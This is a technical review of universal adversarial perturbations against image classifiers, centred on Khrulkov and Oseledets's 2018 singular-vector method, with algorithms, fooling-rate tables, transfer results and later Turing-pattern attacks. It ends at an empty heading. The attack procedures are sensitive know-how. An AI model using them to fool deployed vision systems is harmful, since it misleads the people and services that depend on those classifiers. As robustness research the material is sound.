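# Ivan Oseledets's work on universal adversarial perturbations and neural network robustness

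## Adversarial images and universal perturbations before the 2018 paper

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that changes an image classifier's prediction for most pictures it is added to. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and three co-authors showed in 2016 that such patterns exist. In 2018, Ivan Oseledets and Valentin Khrulkov published a way to compute one from as few as 64 images.

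Oseledets is a Russian numerical mathematician known for the tensor train, a format that stores a many-dimensional table of numbers as a chain of small tables. He joined the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in 2013 and directs the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), according to the biography in DAMDID's *Invited Talks*. Khrulkov was his doctoral student at Skoltech and defended his thesis in January 2021, according to Skoltech's defence notice, *Valentin Khrulkov*.

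### Changing the answer on one image

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class. Networks trained for the ImageNet competition, the usual benchmark in this field, choose among 1,000 classes. If p(x) is the list of probabilities for image x, the predicted class is k(x) = arg max p(x), the class with the highest probability. Inputs at which two classes tie for the highest probability form the decision boundary, and the prediction changes when a change to the pixels moves the image across this boundary.

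Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that networks often give different answers for two pictures that look identical. They took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign x + r to that class. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. They got AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Random noise was far less effective at causing errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while noise with a standard deviation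 of 1 left about half the digits correctly classified.

Researchers use norms to measure how small a perturbation is. The p-norm of a list of numbers v is (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + …) to the power 1/p. For v = (3, −4), the 1-norm is 7, the 2-norm (ordinary length) is 5, and the ∞-norm, which is the largest absolute value in the list, is 4. A limit on the 2-norm allows an attacker to concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, whereas a limit on the ∞-norm caps the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker does best by changing all of them a little.

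That last observation is the idea behind the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. During training a network has a loss, a single number that is high when the correct class y gets a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. The method moves every pixel by the same amount ε in its own bad direction:

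η = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

The perturbed image is x + η, and computing it takes one gradient calculation where Szegedy and colleagues had needed a full search.

Goodfellow and his co-authors also used the method to argue for an explanation of why networks are vulnerable to adversarial images. A purely linear model multiplies the pixels by weights w and adds up the results. Changing the pixels by ε · sign(w) shifts the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so the shift grows with n even if ε stays fixed. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the shift is the sum of 150,528 tiny terms of the same sign. They proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, and their evidence was that such a crude method worked. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper "maxout"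 network one of 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is noticeable, but people can still read the digits. On one ImageNet picture, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

The fast gradient sign method is a white-box attack, which means the attacker has full access to the model's internals, because the gradient depends on the network's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks and covers transfer separately. A perturbation transfers when it also works on a network other than the one it was made for, so a black-box attacker can build a perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the target.

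Szegedy and colleagues had already measured how often adversarial images made for one network fool another. Images that fooled one small MNIST network every time caused 26.2% errors on a network of a different size trained on the same data, and only 5.9% on one trained on the other half of the data. Random noise of similar strength caused 2% to 3% errors. When they increased the distortion by roughly two thirds, to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rates on the two other networks rose to 98% and 43%.

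*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a single-image method that the universal algorithm runs as a subroutine. It looks for the smallest perturbation that moves an image across the decision boundary. For a two-class linear classifier with score f(x) = w·x + b and boundary f = 0, that perturbation is exactly −f(x)w/‖w‖². With more classes, the method computes the distance to each competing class's boundary and chooses the nearest. A deep network's boundaries are curved, so DeepFool approximates them as flat near the current point, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted class changes. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Each took about 0.8 seconds to compute, compared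 with 0.08 seconds for the fast gradient sign method.

### One pattern for many images

All of these methods start afresh with each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a preprint that appeared at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2017, asked for one vector v that would work on nearly all of them. They set two conditions. The p-norm of v must stay below a limit ξ, and for an image drawn at random the chance that k(x + v) differs from k(x) must be at least 1 − δ, with δ the share of failures the attacker will tolerate. Their algorithm builds v up from a set of sample images:

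1. Start with v = 0 and take the first image x.
2. If v already changes the answer on x, go on to the next image.
3. If it does not, use DeepFool to find the shortest extra push that carries x + v over a decision boundary, and add that push to v.
4. If v now breaks the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector that obeys it. With an ∞-norm limit of 10, this means clipping every entry to the range from −10 to 10.
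5. Repeat the whole pass until v changes the answer on the desired share of the sample.

The measure of success is the fooling rate. For a test set X of N images,

fooling rate = (number of images x in X for which arg max p(x + v) ≠ arg max p(x)) / N

This formula doesn't use the true label, so any changed answer counts, including a change from one wrong class to another or from a wrong class to the right one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that pushing a misclassified image over the nearest boundary may correct it. Suppose a network classifies seven of ten pictures correctly, and a perturbation causes errors on four of the seven, corrects one of the other three and moves another from one wrong class to a different one. The fooling rate is 60%, but accuracy falls by only 30 percentage points, from 70% to 40%. This difference matters for networks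 of that period, since GoogLeNet in the DeepFool experiments was wrong on 31.3% of unaltered ImageNet images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 training images and tested them on the 50,000 images of the 2012 ImageNet validation set. They limited the ∞-norm to 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, about 4% of the largest pixel value in a typical picture. They also tested each perturbation on the other networks. The one computed from VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the images. The table shows each network's fooling rate under its own perturbation and under the VGG-19 perturbation.

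| Network tested | Perturbation computed from the same network | Perturbation computed from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

The perturbation computed from VGG-16 transferred slightly better on average, with a fooling rate of about 62% against 61%, and those from the remaining four networks transferred less well. The perturbation computed from GoogLeNet had fooling rates between 39% and 46% on the other five networks. Retraining was a weak defence. After five extra rounds of training on perturbed images, VGG-F still had a fooling rate of 76.2% under a newly computed perturbation, and after the procedure was repeated the rate was 80.0%.

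The algorithm needed many images to work well, which left room for later work to improve on it. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, it fooled GoogLeNet on a little over 30% of the validation set. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that about 2,000 images are enough for a fooling rate of 50%. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, the 2017 preprint of their 2018 paper, Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the older code on 128 images and got a fooling rate of roughly 20% after ten minutes. They estimated that reaching 60% would take about 3,000 images. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate comes from the GoogLeNet curve in the 2016 paper and their own test used VGG-19.

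The update rule partly explains the need for a large sample. Each push is the shortest that fools one particular image, and the clipping step or a later push can partly undo it. With a small sample the algorithm may also stop too soon, since it stops once v fools enough of that sample, whether or not v works on other photographs. A later modification by Dai and Shu fits this explanation. Instead of the shortest push, they chose one pointing in much the same direction as the previous push, and gained 9% in fooling rate, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*. The algorithm could also be slow. At DeepFool's 0.8 seconds per image, a pass over 10,000 images in which v fooled none of them would take more than two hours.

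To explain why one vector fools a network on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors compared theirs with random vectors of the same 2-norm. On CaffeNet, their vector fooled the network on 85% of images and the random ones on 10%. They then computed the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many validation images. Most of these perturbations lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, whereas they would have spread evenly over the input space if the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions. A random vector drawn from the span of the subspace's 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. This is good evidence that the shared directions matter, though a good part of the effect still depends on the algorithm's choice of a particular direction within the subspace.

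### Jacobians and the power method

Another way to look for a damaging direction is to find where a network magnifies small changes most. A network computes in stages, called layers, and each layer's output is a function f of the input image x. A small change ε to x changes the layer's output by approximately Jε, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. Each row of J corresponds to one output number and each column to one input number.

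At the point (1, 1), the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁³, 4x₁ + 5x₂) has a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Multiplying the Jacobian by the input change (0.01, 0.01) gives an estimated output change of (0.03, 0.09), close to the true change of (0.0303, 0.09). The 2-norm grows by a factor of about 6.7. The input change (0.01, −0.01) has the same 2-norm, but its estimated output change is (0.03, −0.01), a growth factor of only 2.2, or about a third of the growth in the first direction.

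The power method finds the direction of greatest growth. It multiplies a starting vector by J, then by the transpose Jᵀ (J with its rows and columns exchanged), rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. In the example, JᵀJ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Multiplying the starting vector (1, 0) by JᵀJ gives (25, 20), which rescales to (0.781, 0.625).

| Rounds completed | Direction | Growth factor under J |
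|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.000, 0.000) | 5.000 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 6.672 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | 6.708 |
| 3 | (0.708, 0.706) | 6.708 |

The directions approach (0.707, 0.707), the leading singular vector of J, and the growth factor approaches √45 ≈ 6.708, J's largest singular value. In this example, each round shrinks the component along the other singular vector by a factor of nine relative to the component along the leading one. The procedure only multiplies vectors by J and Jᵀ, so it can be used even when a matrix is too large to write down.

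Singular values have been part of the study of adversarial images from the start. Szegedy and colleagues used the largest singular value of each layer's weights in AlexNet to compute an upper bound on how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and the eight of them multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one proves little, as they noted, because there may be no single input change that reaches the maximum in every layer. They proposed penalising large bounds during training. Their calculation did not produce a perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets sought a perturbation vector, using a version of the power method for other norms that works on the Jacobians of many images at once.

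## Attack experiments: the 2018 method and its results on ImageNet

Khrulkov and Oseledets aimed their attack at a hidden layer, one between the input image and the final list of probabilities. They reasoned that a pattern strongly disturbing such a layer would probably change the network's answer too. Their method needs no image labels and, unlike the 2016 algorithm, doesn't search for decision boundaries.

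### How the method finds a pattern

Let f(x) be the hidden layer's output for image x, and J(x) the Jacobian of f at x, so that a small perturbation ε changes the output by about J(x)ε. For a single image, the most disruptive ε of a given p-norm is the one that maximizes the q-norm of J(x)ε. If the p-norm is 1, this ε is the (p,q)-singular vector of J(x), and the q-norm of J(x)ε is the (p,q)-singular value. Doubling ε doubles J(x)ε, so the attacker can compute the vector once and scale it to any size limit, whereas the 2016 algorithm has to run again when the limit changes.

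A universal perturbation has to disturb the layer on many images at once. Khrulkov and Oseledets therefore took a small random batch of images and added up the disturbances:

maximise Σⱼ Σₖ |(J(xⱼ)ε)ₖ|^q, with the p-norm of ε fixed

Here j runs over the images and k over the layer's outputs. Stacking the Jacobians of all the images vertically gives a matrix A, and the terms in the double sum come from the entries of Aε. The best ε for the whole batch is therefore the (p,q)-singular vector of A.

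For 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, this matrix has about 7.7 trillion entries and would take up roughly 30 terabytes. The power method can run without storing it, because the products of A and Aᵀ with vectors can be computed by automatic differentiation, which deep-learning software uses to compute gradients. The gradient of v·f(x) with respect to x is J(x)ᵀv. Since (J(x)ᵀv)·u is linear in v, its gradient with respect to v is the other product, J(x)u.

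The ordinary power method handles only the case p = q = 2. For other norms, Khrulkov and Oseledets used a generalisation that the mathematician David Boyd published in 1974. One round has five steps:

1. Multiply the current vector x by A.
2. Replace each entry u of the result by sign(u)·|u|^(q−1).
3. Multiply by Aᵀ, and call the result g.
4. Replace each entry g of that vector by sign(g)·|g|^(p′−1), where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1.
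5. Rescale the vector so that its p-norm is 1.

With p = q = 2, both exponents are 1 and steps 2 and 4 change nothing, which leaves the ordinary power method. With p = ∞, p′ is 1 and the exponent in step 4 is 0, so every non-zero entry of g becomes +1 or −1. The ∞-norm is then already 1, and the whole round reduces to

x ← sign(g)

Once multiplied by 10, the finished pattern raises or lowers each colour value in the picture by exactly 10, except where the entry in g is zero. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2025) changed the iteration to produce patterns with many zero entries.

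Taking signs makes sense because g is proportional to the gradient of the double sum, and among all vectors with entries between −1 and 1, sign(g) points furthest along this gradient. The double sum is also convex, so it never falls below its tangent planes, and a move to sign(g) therefore cannot lower it. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan, 2010) credits Boyd with proving that his iteration never lowers the value it is meant to maximise.

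It can still get stuck. For the matrix in the earlier example, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and with p = ∞ and q = 2, one round from the starting vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1). Multiplying this by the matrix gives (3, 9), which has the best 2-norm, about 9.5. From (1, −0.9), one round gives g = (7, −2.5) and hence (1, −1), and every later round returns (1, −1). Its product with the matrix is (3, −1), with a 2-norm of about 3.2, a third of the best value. The ordinary power method would escape from this starting point.

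With p = ∞, the task is to choose a plus or minus sign for each of an image's 150,528 colour values. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the best choice when q is greater than 2. *Computing the norm of nonnegative matrices and the log-Sobolev constant* (Gautier, Hein and Tudisco, 2020) gives conditions under which Boyd's method does reach the maximum, but only for matrices without negative entries. The Jacobian of an image classifier has entries of both signs, so the singular values that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed are lower bounds on the true maxima, though an attack can succeed without the best pattern.

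The fast gradient sign method is a special case of the same calculation. For a single image, with the loss as the "layer", the Jacobian is one row, the gradient g of the loss, and the task is to maximise |g·ε|. If the ∞-norm of ε is 1, the solution is sign(g) or its negative, which lowers the loss instead of raising it. Khrulkov and Oseledets mistakenly describe this as the case p = 1. With p = 1, the best choice puts the entire change into the one pixel whose gradient is largest in absolute value. For g = (3, −4), the p = ∞ solution is (1, −1), which gives 7, and the p = 1 solution is (0, −1), which gives 4. The vector (1, −1) has a 1-norm of 2, which exceeds the p = 1 limit. The mistake does not affect the experiments, which all used p = ∞.

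### Fooling rates on three networks

Khrulkov and Oseledets tested VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with an ∞-norm limit of 10. They computed all the patterns in their main tables from the same 64 images, with q = 10. A larger q gives more weight to the largest outputs. With q = 10, an output twice as large as another gets 512 times the weight in step 2. With q = ∞, only the largest output would matter, and they chose 10 as a smoother substitute.

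| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | block2_pool | 1,165.74 | 52% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv1 | 2,200.08 | 39% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv2 | 3,146.66 | 50% |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv3 | 6,282.64 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block2_pool | 784.82 | 60% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv1 | 1,274.99 | 33% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv2 | 1,600.77 | 50% |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv3 | 3,063.72 | 52% |
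| ResNet50 | conv1 | 59.69 | 44% |
| ResNet50 | res3c_branch2a | 19.21 | 35% |
| ResNet50 | bn5a_branch2c | 138.81 | 34% |
| ResNet50 | activation_8 | 15.55 | 34% |

The best fooling rates are 52%, 60% and 44%. With 50,000 test images, random variation in the choice of test images changes these figures by only a fraction of a percentage point. The effect of the choice of the 64 images is harder to judge, because the main tables use only one batch. However, neither changing the batch between rounds of the power method nor using a larger batch affected the fooling rate much, which suggests that the choice matters little.

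Using only 16 images and the block2_pool layer of VGG-19, the 2018 method produced a pattern with a fooling rate of 56%. So few images were probably enough because each one supplies a lot of information. The layer has 401,408 outputs, and each output adds a row to the stacked matrix for every image, whereas the 2016 algorithm updates its pattern at most once per image in each pass. Yan and Tian (2025) needed no images in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, because they used the singular vectors of a network's weights.

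Khrulkov and Oseledets also varied q and found the highest fooling rate near q = 5. At that setting, the rate levelled off at roughly 63% as they added images. The 2016 algorithm does better when images are plentiful, reaching 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images. The singular-vector method gains little from more than a few dozen images, probably because it maximises the disturbance in one layer, which is only a proxy for how many of the network's answers change.

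The calculation is quick. On one NVIDIA Tesla K80 graphics card, a round of the power method at block2_pool took about 0.06 seconds per image. A batch of 32 images and 30 rounds therefore take

0.06 × 32 × 30 = 57.6 seconds

This is enough for a fooling rate of about 60%. The timing excludes the software's one-time setup of the matrix products. The 2016 algorithm needed ten minutes on the same hardware to reach 20% with 128 images.

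The paper also lists the top predictions for four photographs on each network. VGG-19 correctly classified a plate of mashed potato with a probability of 68.3%, but after the attack its top prediction was "flatworm", at 26.5%. ResNet50 went from 94.2% for mashed potato to 21.7% for "stole". Khrulkov and Oseledets say that the new top prediction usually has a low probability, but in five of the twelve cases its probability is higher than that of the original prediction. On VGG-16, the top prediction for one photograph changed from "fountain" at 55.0% to "carousel" at 61.4%.

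They suggest that the low probabilities may mean that the attack moves images away from the decision boundary. To test this, they increased the strength of the pattern on one photograph step by step. The highest probability fell until it roughly equalled the second highest. This suggests that the image moved towards the boundary, where the top two classes are equally probable. The top probability sometimes fell similarly in images on which the attack failed, so the fooling rate does not measure all of the damage.

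### Transfer between the networks

For the transfer test, Khrulkov and Oseledets took the best pattern from each network and tried it on the other two.

| Network tested | Pattern from VGG-16 | Pattern from VGG-19 | Pattern from ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 60% | 39% |
| VGG-19 | 48% | 60% | 38% |
| ResNet50 | 41% | 47% | 44% |

The perturbation computed from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 eight percentage points more often than VGG-16's own perturbation did, and it fooled ResNet50 three points more often than ResNet50's own did. In the 2016 experiments, by contrast, each of the six networks was most vulnerable to its own perturbation.

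This result helps an attacker who has no access to the target network, but it also exposes a weakness in the method. If a pattern computed for another network fools VGG-16 more often than a pattern of the same size computed for VGG-16 itself, then the attack did not find the best pattern for VGG-16. The power method may have stopped at a poor solution, or a large response in the chosen layer may be an imperfect predictor of changed classifications.

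### The singular value as a measure of robustness

The paper's introduction proposes that the largest singular value could measure a network's robustness. The fooling rates offer little support for this. The tabulated layer with the largest singular value does not have the highest fooling rate in any of the three networks, and in both VGG networks the layer with the smallest value has the highest rate.

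Khrulkov and Oseledets concede that a higher value in a given layer need not mean a higher fooling rate, and they base their argument on a comparison between networks. They write that a graph of the values for all layers shows generally larger values for VGG-19 than for VGG-16, and larger values for VGG-16 than for ResNet50. This would match the order of the best fooling rates. But at all four layers that they tabulate for both VGG networks, VGG-16 has the larger value, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. The text and the table can both be right if VGG-19 has the larger values at other layers. Even so, at the layer that produced each VGG network's best attack, VGG-19 had the smaller value but was easier to fool.

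ResNet50 does fit the proposal, since its singular values are much smaller and its best fooling rate is the lowest of the three. But three networks are too few to settle whether the proposal holds, because a random ranking of them would match the ranking by fooling rate one time in six. The gap between the two VGG networks may also depend on the particular trained copies. When four Skoltech students repeated Khrulkov and Oseledets's experiment with other copies, the two networks had nearly equal singular values at block2_pool and fooling rates of about 56% each.

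A more basic problem with comparing raw singular values is that they depend on the scale of each layer's output. In a network such as VGG, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the final answer for every image unchanged. The network is just as vulnerable as before, but the singular value at the first of these layers is ten times as large. A usable measure would have to correct for this scale.

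### Noise, edges and a proposed defence

Some of the changed answers might come from the size of the perturbation, whatever its shape. Adding a random pattern of +10s and −10s to the same images would test this, but Khrulkov and Oseledets report no such control. The random vectors in the 2016 paper fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images, but their 2-norm was only 2,000, compared with about 3,880 for a pattern that changes every colour value by 10.

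*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) provides a closer comparison, reporting a fooling rate of 8–10% for random perturbations with the same pixel limit on ImageNet. Noise is also weak compared with perturbations made for single images. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random perturbations caused errors on at most 2.5% of images, on VGG19 and ResNet50. They were drawn from a ball whose width was ten times the length of the adversarial perturbation. The pattern itself therefore very likely accounts for most of the 60% fooling rate on VGG-19.

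Khrulkov and Oseledets think the pattern works by disrupting the network's edge detection. Several of their perturbations look like the images that Chris Olah and two colleagues made in 2017 to show what activates individual units in GoogLeNet, especially units in an early layer that detects edges. On this reading, the attack fills the picture with false edges and ruins the first stage of recognition. In a Skoltech news article (2018), Khrulkov compared the effect to "a beam of light blinding the network".

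Some of their results fit this account. If all image classifiers begin by detecting edges, a pattern of false edges should transfer between them, as VGG-19's did. Early layers also gave the best attack on each network. But depth can't be the only factor, because the fooling rate on VGG-19 drops from 60% to 33% one layer after block2_pool and then rises back to 50%. The resemblance to Olah's images is weaker evidence than it seems. Those images maximise the response of a unit inside the network, and the attack maximises the response of a whole layer, so the pictures would probably look similar even if edges didn't cause the wrong answers. A direct test would be to add edge-like noise of equal strength, generated without using any network's Jacobian. Oseledets's group later looked for a mathematical explanation of the stripes and spots in such patterns.

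The edge account and the strength of the early layers led Khrulkov and Oseledets to suggest a defence. During training, the loss would include an extra penalty,

Σᵢ (largest singular value of Jᵢ)^q

where i runs over a few chosen layers, preferably early ones, and Jᵢ is the stacked Jacobian of layer i for the current batch of training images. The network would then learn weights that amplify small changes less. They left the idea untested.

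The penalty has at least two problems. A network could shrink it by scaling down the output of the penalised layer and scaling up the next layer's weights, without becoming any harder to fool. The penalty is also slow to compute. At the speed of the 2018 attack, computing it for one layer and a batch of 32 images would take about a minute, so one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take nearly four weeks on the same graphics card. Fewer rounds of the power method would reduce this time. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) later tested a related penalty on the Jacobian of the network's final output instead of its hidden layers, and reported up to a fourfold gain in robustness.

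In the Skoltech article, which appeared in August 2018 after the paper's presentation at CVPR, Oseledets concluded that "people should be cautious when using machine learning in large-scale deployment". He gave malicious content in online videos as an example, and Khrulkov mentioned facial recognition. They tested neither in their experiments, which added patterns directly to the pixel values of still photographs and used three networks that chose from the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. The transfer test comes closest to the situation Oseledets had in mind, because it shows that someone with access only to VGG-19 could change ResNet50's answer on 47% of pictures.

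## Mathematical analysis: why the perturbations form patterns, and how often a classifier may fail

Khrulkov and Oseledets's perturbations are full of regular stripes and spots, although they did not design their method to produce such patterns. Later work traced the patterns to convolution, the basic operation of the networks the two researchers attacked. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position.

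### Waves that convolutional networks amplify

Tsuzuku and Sato (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, started from the known fact that convolution changes a wave's strength but not its frequency. For example, with the kernel (−1, 2, −1) and a row of pixels whose ends join up, the constant row (1, 1, 1, 1) gives zeros, the slow wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), and the fast wave (1, −1, 1, −1) gives (4, −4, 4, −4). The kernel multiplies these inputs by 0, 2 and 4, so the input that this layer amplifies most is a wave.

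They proved that the same holds for a stack of convolutional layers, if the stack has no nonlinear steps and the image wraps around at its edges. Each singular vector is then a single Fourier wave, with one weight for each colour channel. Layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies.

Real networks have nonlinear steps, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the idea by adding one wave at a time to images and recording the fooling rate. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, the best wave fooled a VGG network on 95.8% of images. Networks without convolution, trained on the same datasets, mostly had no comparable weak frequencies. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from the architecture, not from the photographs.

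On ImageNet, they tested a single wave against four networks, with an ∞-norm limit of 10. It fooled GoogLeNet on 34.6% of images and VGG-16 on 49.7%, while random noise within the same limit fooled the four networks on 8% to 12%. They also examined the perturbations published by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and found that these were strongest at the low and middle frequencies to which the networks were sensitive.

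### From the power method to Turing patterns

Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy, Oseledets and colleagues noticed that the 2018 perturbations look like Turing patterns (*Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, 2020; AAAI conference, 2021), the stripes and spots that Alan Turing derived in 1952 from a model of two chemicals that react and diffuse. Biologists use these patterns to model markings on fish and leopards.

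In 1984, D. A. Young found a simple way to generate such patterns with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same update rule. Each cell holds +1 or −1. Its new value is the sign of a weighted sum of its neighbours' values, where near neighbours have a positive weight and those in a surrounding ring have weight −1. The weights sum to zero.

A single row of cells shows how the rule fixes the size of the markings. In this example, each cell's total is a weighted sum in which the cell and its two nearest neighbours have weight 4/3, and the next two cells on each side have weight −1. If a cell with a total of zero keeps its value, a lone +1 in a row of −1s grows into a patch three cells wide after one round and then stays that width.

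Tursynbek and colleagues showed that the 2018 iteration approximately follows a rule of this form when q = 2 and p = ∞. With these norms, one step of the power method is

ε ← sign(Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)ε)

where the sum runs over the images in the batch. The networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given image. The Jacobian of the first layer is then D(x)M. Here M is the convolution, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Since D(x) is its own square and its own transpose,

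J(x)ᵀJ(x) = MᵀD(x)M

Only D(x) depends on the image. Averaging over many images replaces its zeros and ones with the share of images for which each unit is on. If this share is the same number c for every unit, the average is cMᵀM. Apart from a narrow border, MᵀM is itself a convolution with some kernel Y, and the positive factor c does not affect any sign. The step becomes

ε ← sign(Y ∗ ε)

where ∗ stands for convolution. This is Young's rule with a different kernel.

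The argument shows that the step is a convolution followed by taking the sign, but not that a trained network's kernel has Young's shape, positive in the centre and negative around it. Edge detectors would give it that shape. For example, subtracting neighbouring pixels with the kernel (−1, 1) gives Y = (−1, 2, −1), which also sums to zero. Khrulkov and Oseledets's suggestion that the patterns disrupt edge detection therefore fits well with the later derivation.

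### Assumptions and checks

The derivation makes three assumptions about the ReLU units. The result for the first layer needs only the first of them.

- Every unit in a layer is on for about the same share of images.
- Whether units are on in one layer is independent of whether units are on in another.
- How often two units in the same layer are on together depends only on their positions relative to each other.

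Tursynbek and colleagues tested whether the shares were equal by measuring six ReLU layers of VGG-19. The average share ranged from 65% in the first layer to 31% in the fourth. Within each layer, the units' shares were similar but not identical, with a standard deviation between 8% and 17% of the average.

For independence between layers, they counted how often corresponding units in two layers were in the same state. The result rose from 0.48 for layers 1 and 2 to 0.61 for layers 7 and 8, and they took 0.5 to mean no correlation. That benchmark is right only if units are on half the time. If units are on 65% of the time in one layer and 43% in the next, independent units agree with a probability of

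0.65 × 0.43 + 0.35 × 0.57 ≈ 0.48

Independence predicts 0.48, 0.53 and 0.55 for the three pairs of layers whose shares they list, and they measured 0.48, 0.52 and 0.55. Their data therefore support the assumption better than their benchmark suggests, although an average over all units can hide dependence between particular ones. They defend the assumption about relative positions only by arguing that, over a large batch, no position in the image should be special. This can only be roughly true, because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

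Two other observations support the theory. Changing the batch of images hardly affected the pattern or its fooling rate, even when every image in the batch was plain white. The stripes and spots also grew as the attack moved through the first 15 layers of VGG-19, as expected if each additional convolution widens the kernel Y.

The theory covers less than the full 2018 method. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used q = 10, which puts a nonlinear step between the two matrix products, so the averaging argument no longer applies. The derivation also excludes pooling layers, one of which was their best layer in each VGG network, and skip connections, which ResNet50 has. It is weaker for deep layers, where the kernel covers much of the image and border effects grow. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, combine parts of an image with weights that depend on the image itself, so they lack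 the fixed kernel that the averaging argument needs. The theory explains which patterns disturb a layer most, but not why that disturbance changes the network's answer.

### Turing patterns as attacks

If the patterns depend so little on particular images, an attacker should be able to make them without the network. Tursynbek and colleagues generated Turing patterns with the automaton and tested them on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, again with a limit of 10. They then tuned the patterns with an evolutionary search, which tries many candidates and keeps varying the best. The search used the fooling rate on 512 training images and needed no access to the network's weights.

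| Pattern | MobileNetV2 | VGG-19 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Turing pattern | 52.8% | 52.6% | 45.3% |
| Tuned starting grid and size of the kernel's centre | 56.2% | 55.4% | 47.2% |
| Tuned starting grid and all kernel weights | 90.6% | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Tuned, with each colour channel computed from the other two | 94.8% | 77.5% | 53.1% |

The 2018 paper did not include a test with edge-like noise, and the random patterns come close to one. On VGG-19 they reached 53%, not far below the singular-vector method's 60% and several times the rate for unstructured noise. Most of the 2018 attack's success on that network therefore probably comes from the pattern's general texture. The experiment can't separate the effect of false edges from that of sensitive frequencies, because a striped pattern has both.

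Much of the gain from tuning depends on colour. When the automaton treated the three colour channels separately, tuned patterns fooled MobileNetV2 and VGG-19 on only 61% of images. Tuning can also make a pattern less effective against other networks. The pattern that fooled MobileNetV2 on 94.8% of images fooled InceptionV3 on 35.0%, ten percentage points less than a random Turing pattern did.

Many of the tuned patterns are nearly single waves, which makes sense because repeated convolution favours the frequency that the kernel amplifies most. When Tursynbek and colleagues removed all but the strongest frequencies from patterns made for VGG-19, the fooling rate stayed at about 78%.

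They also report that Turing patterns beat the Fourier attack on VGG-16, by 81.2% to 53.3%, while using two parameters instead of 150,528. The parameter count is misleading, because Tsuzuku and Sato also searched over only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequency. The 53.3% comes from a single wave that they fixed for four networks, so the figures do not show which kind of pattern is stronger.

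### From attacks to certificates

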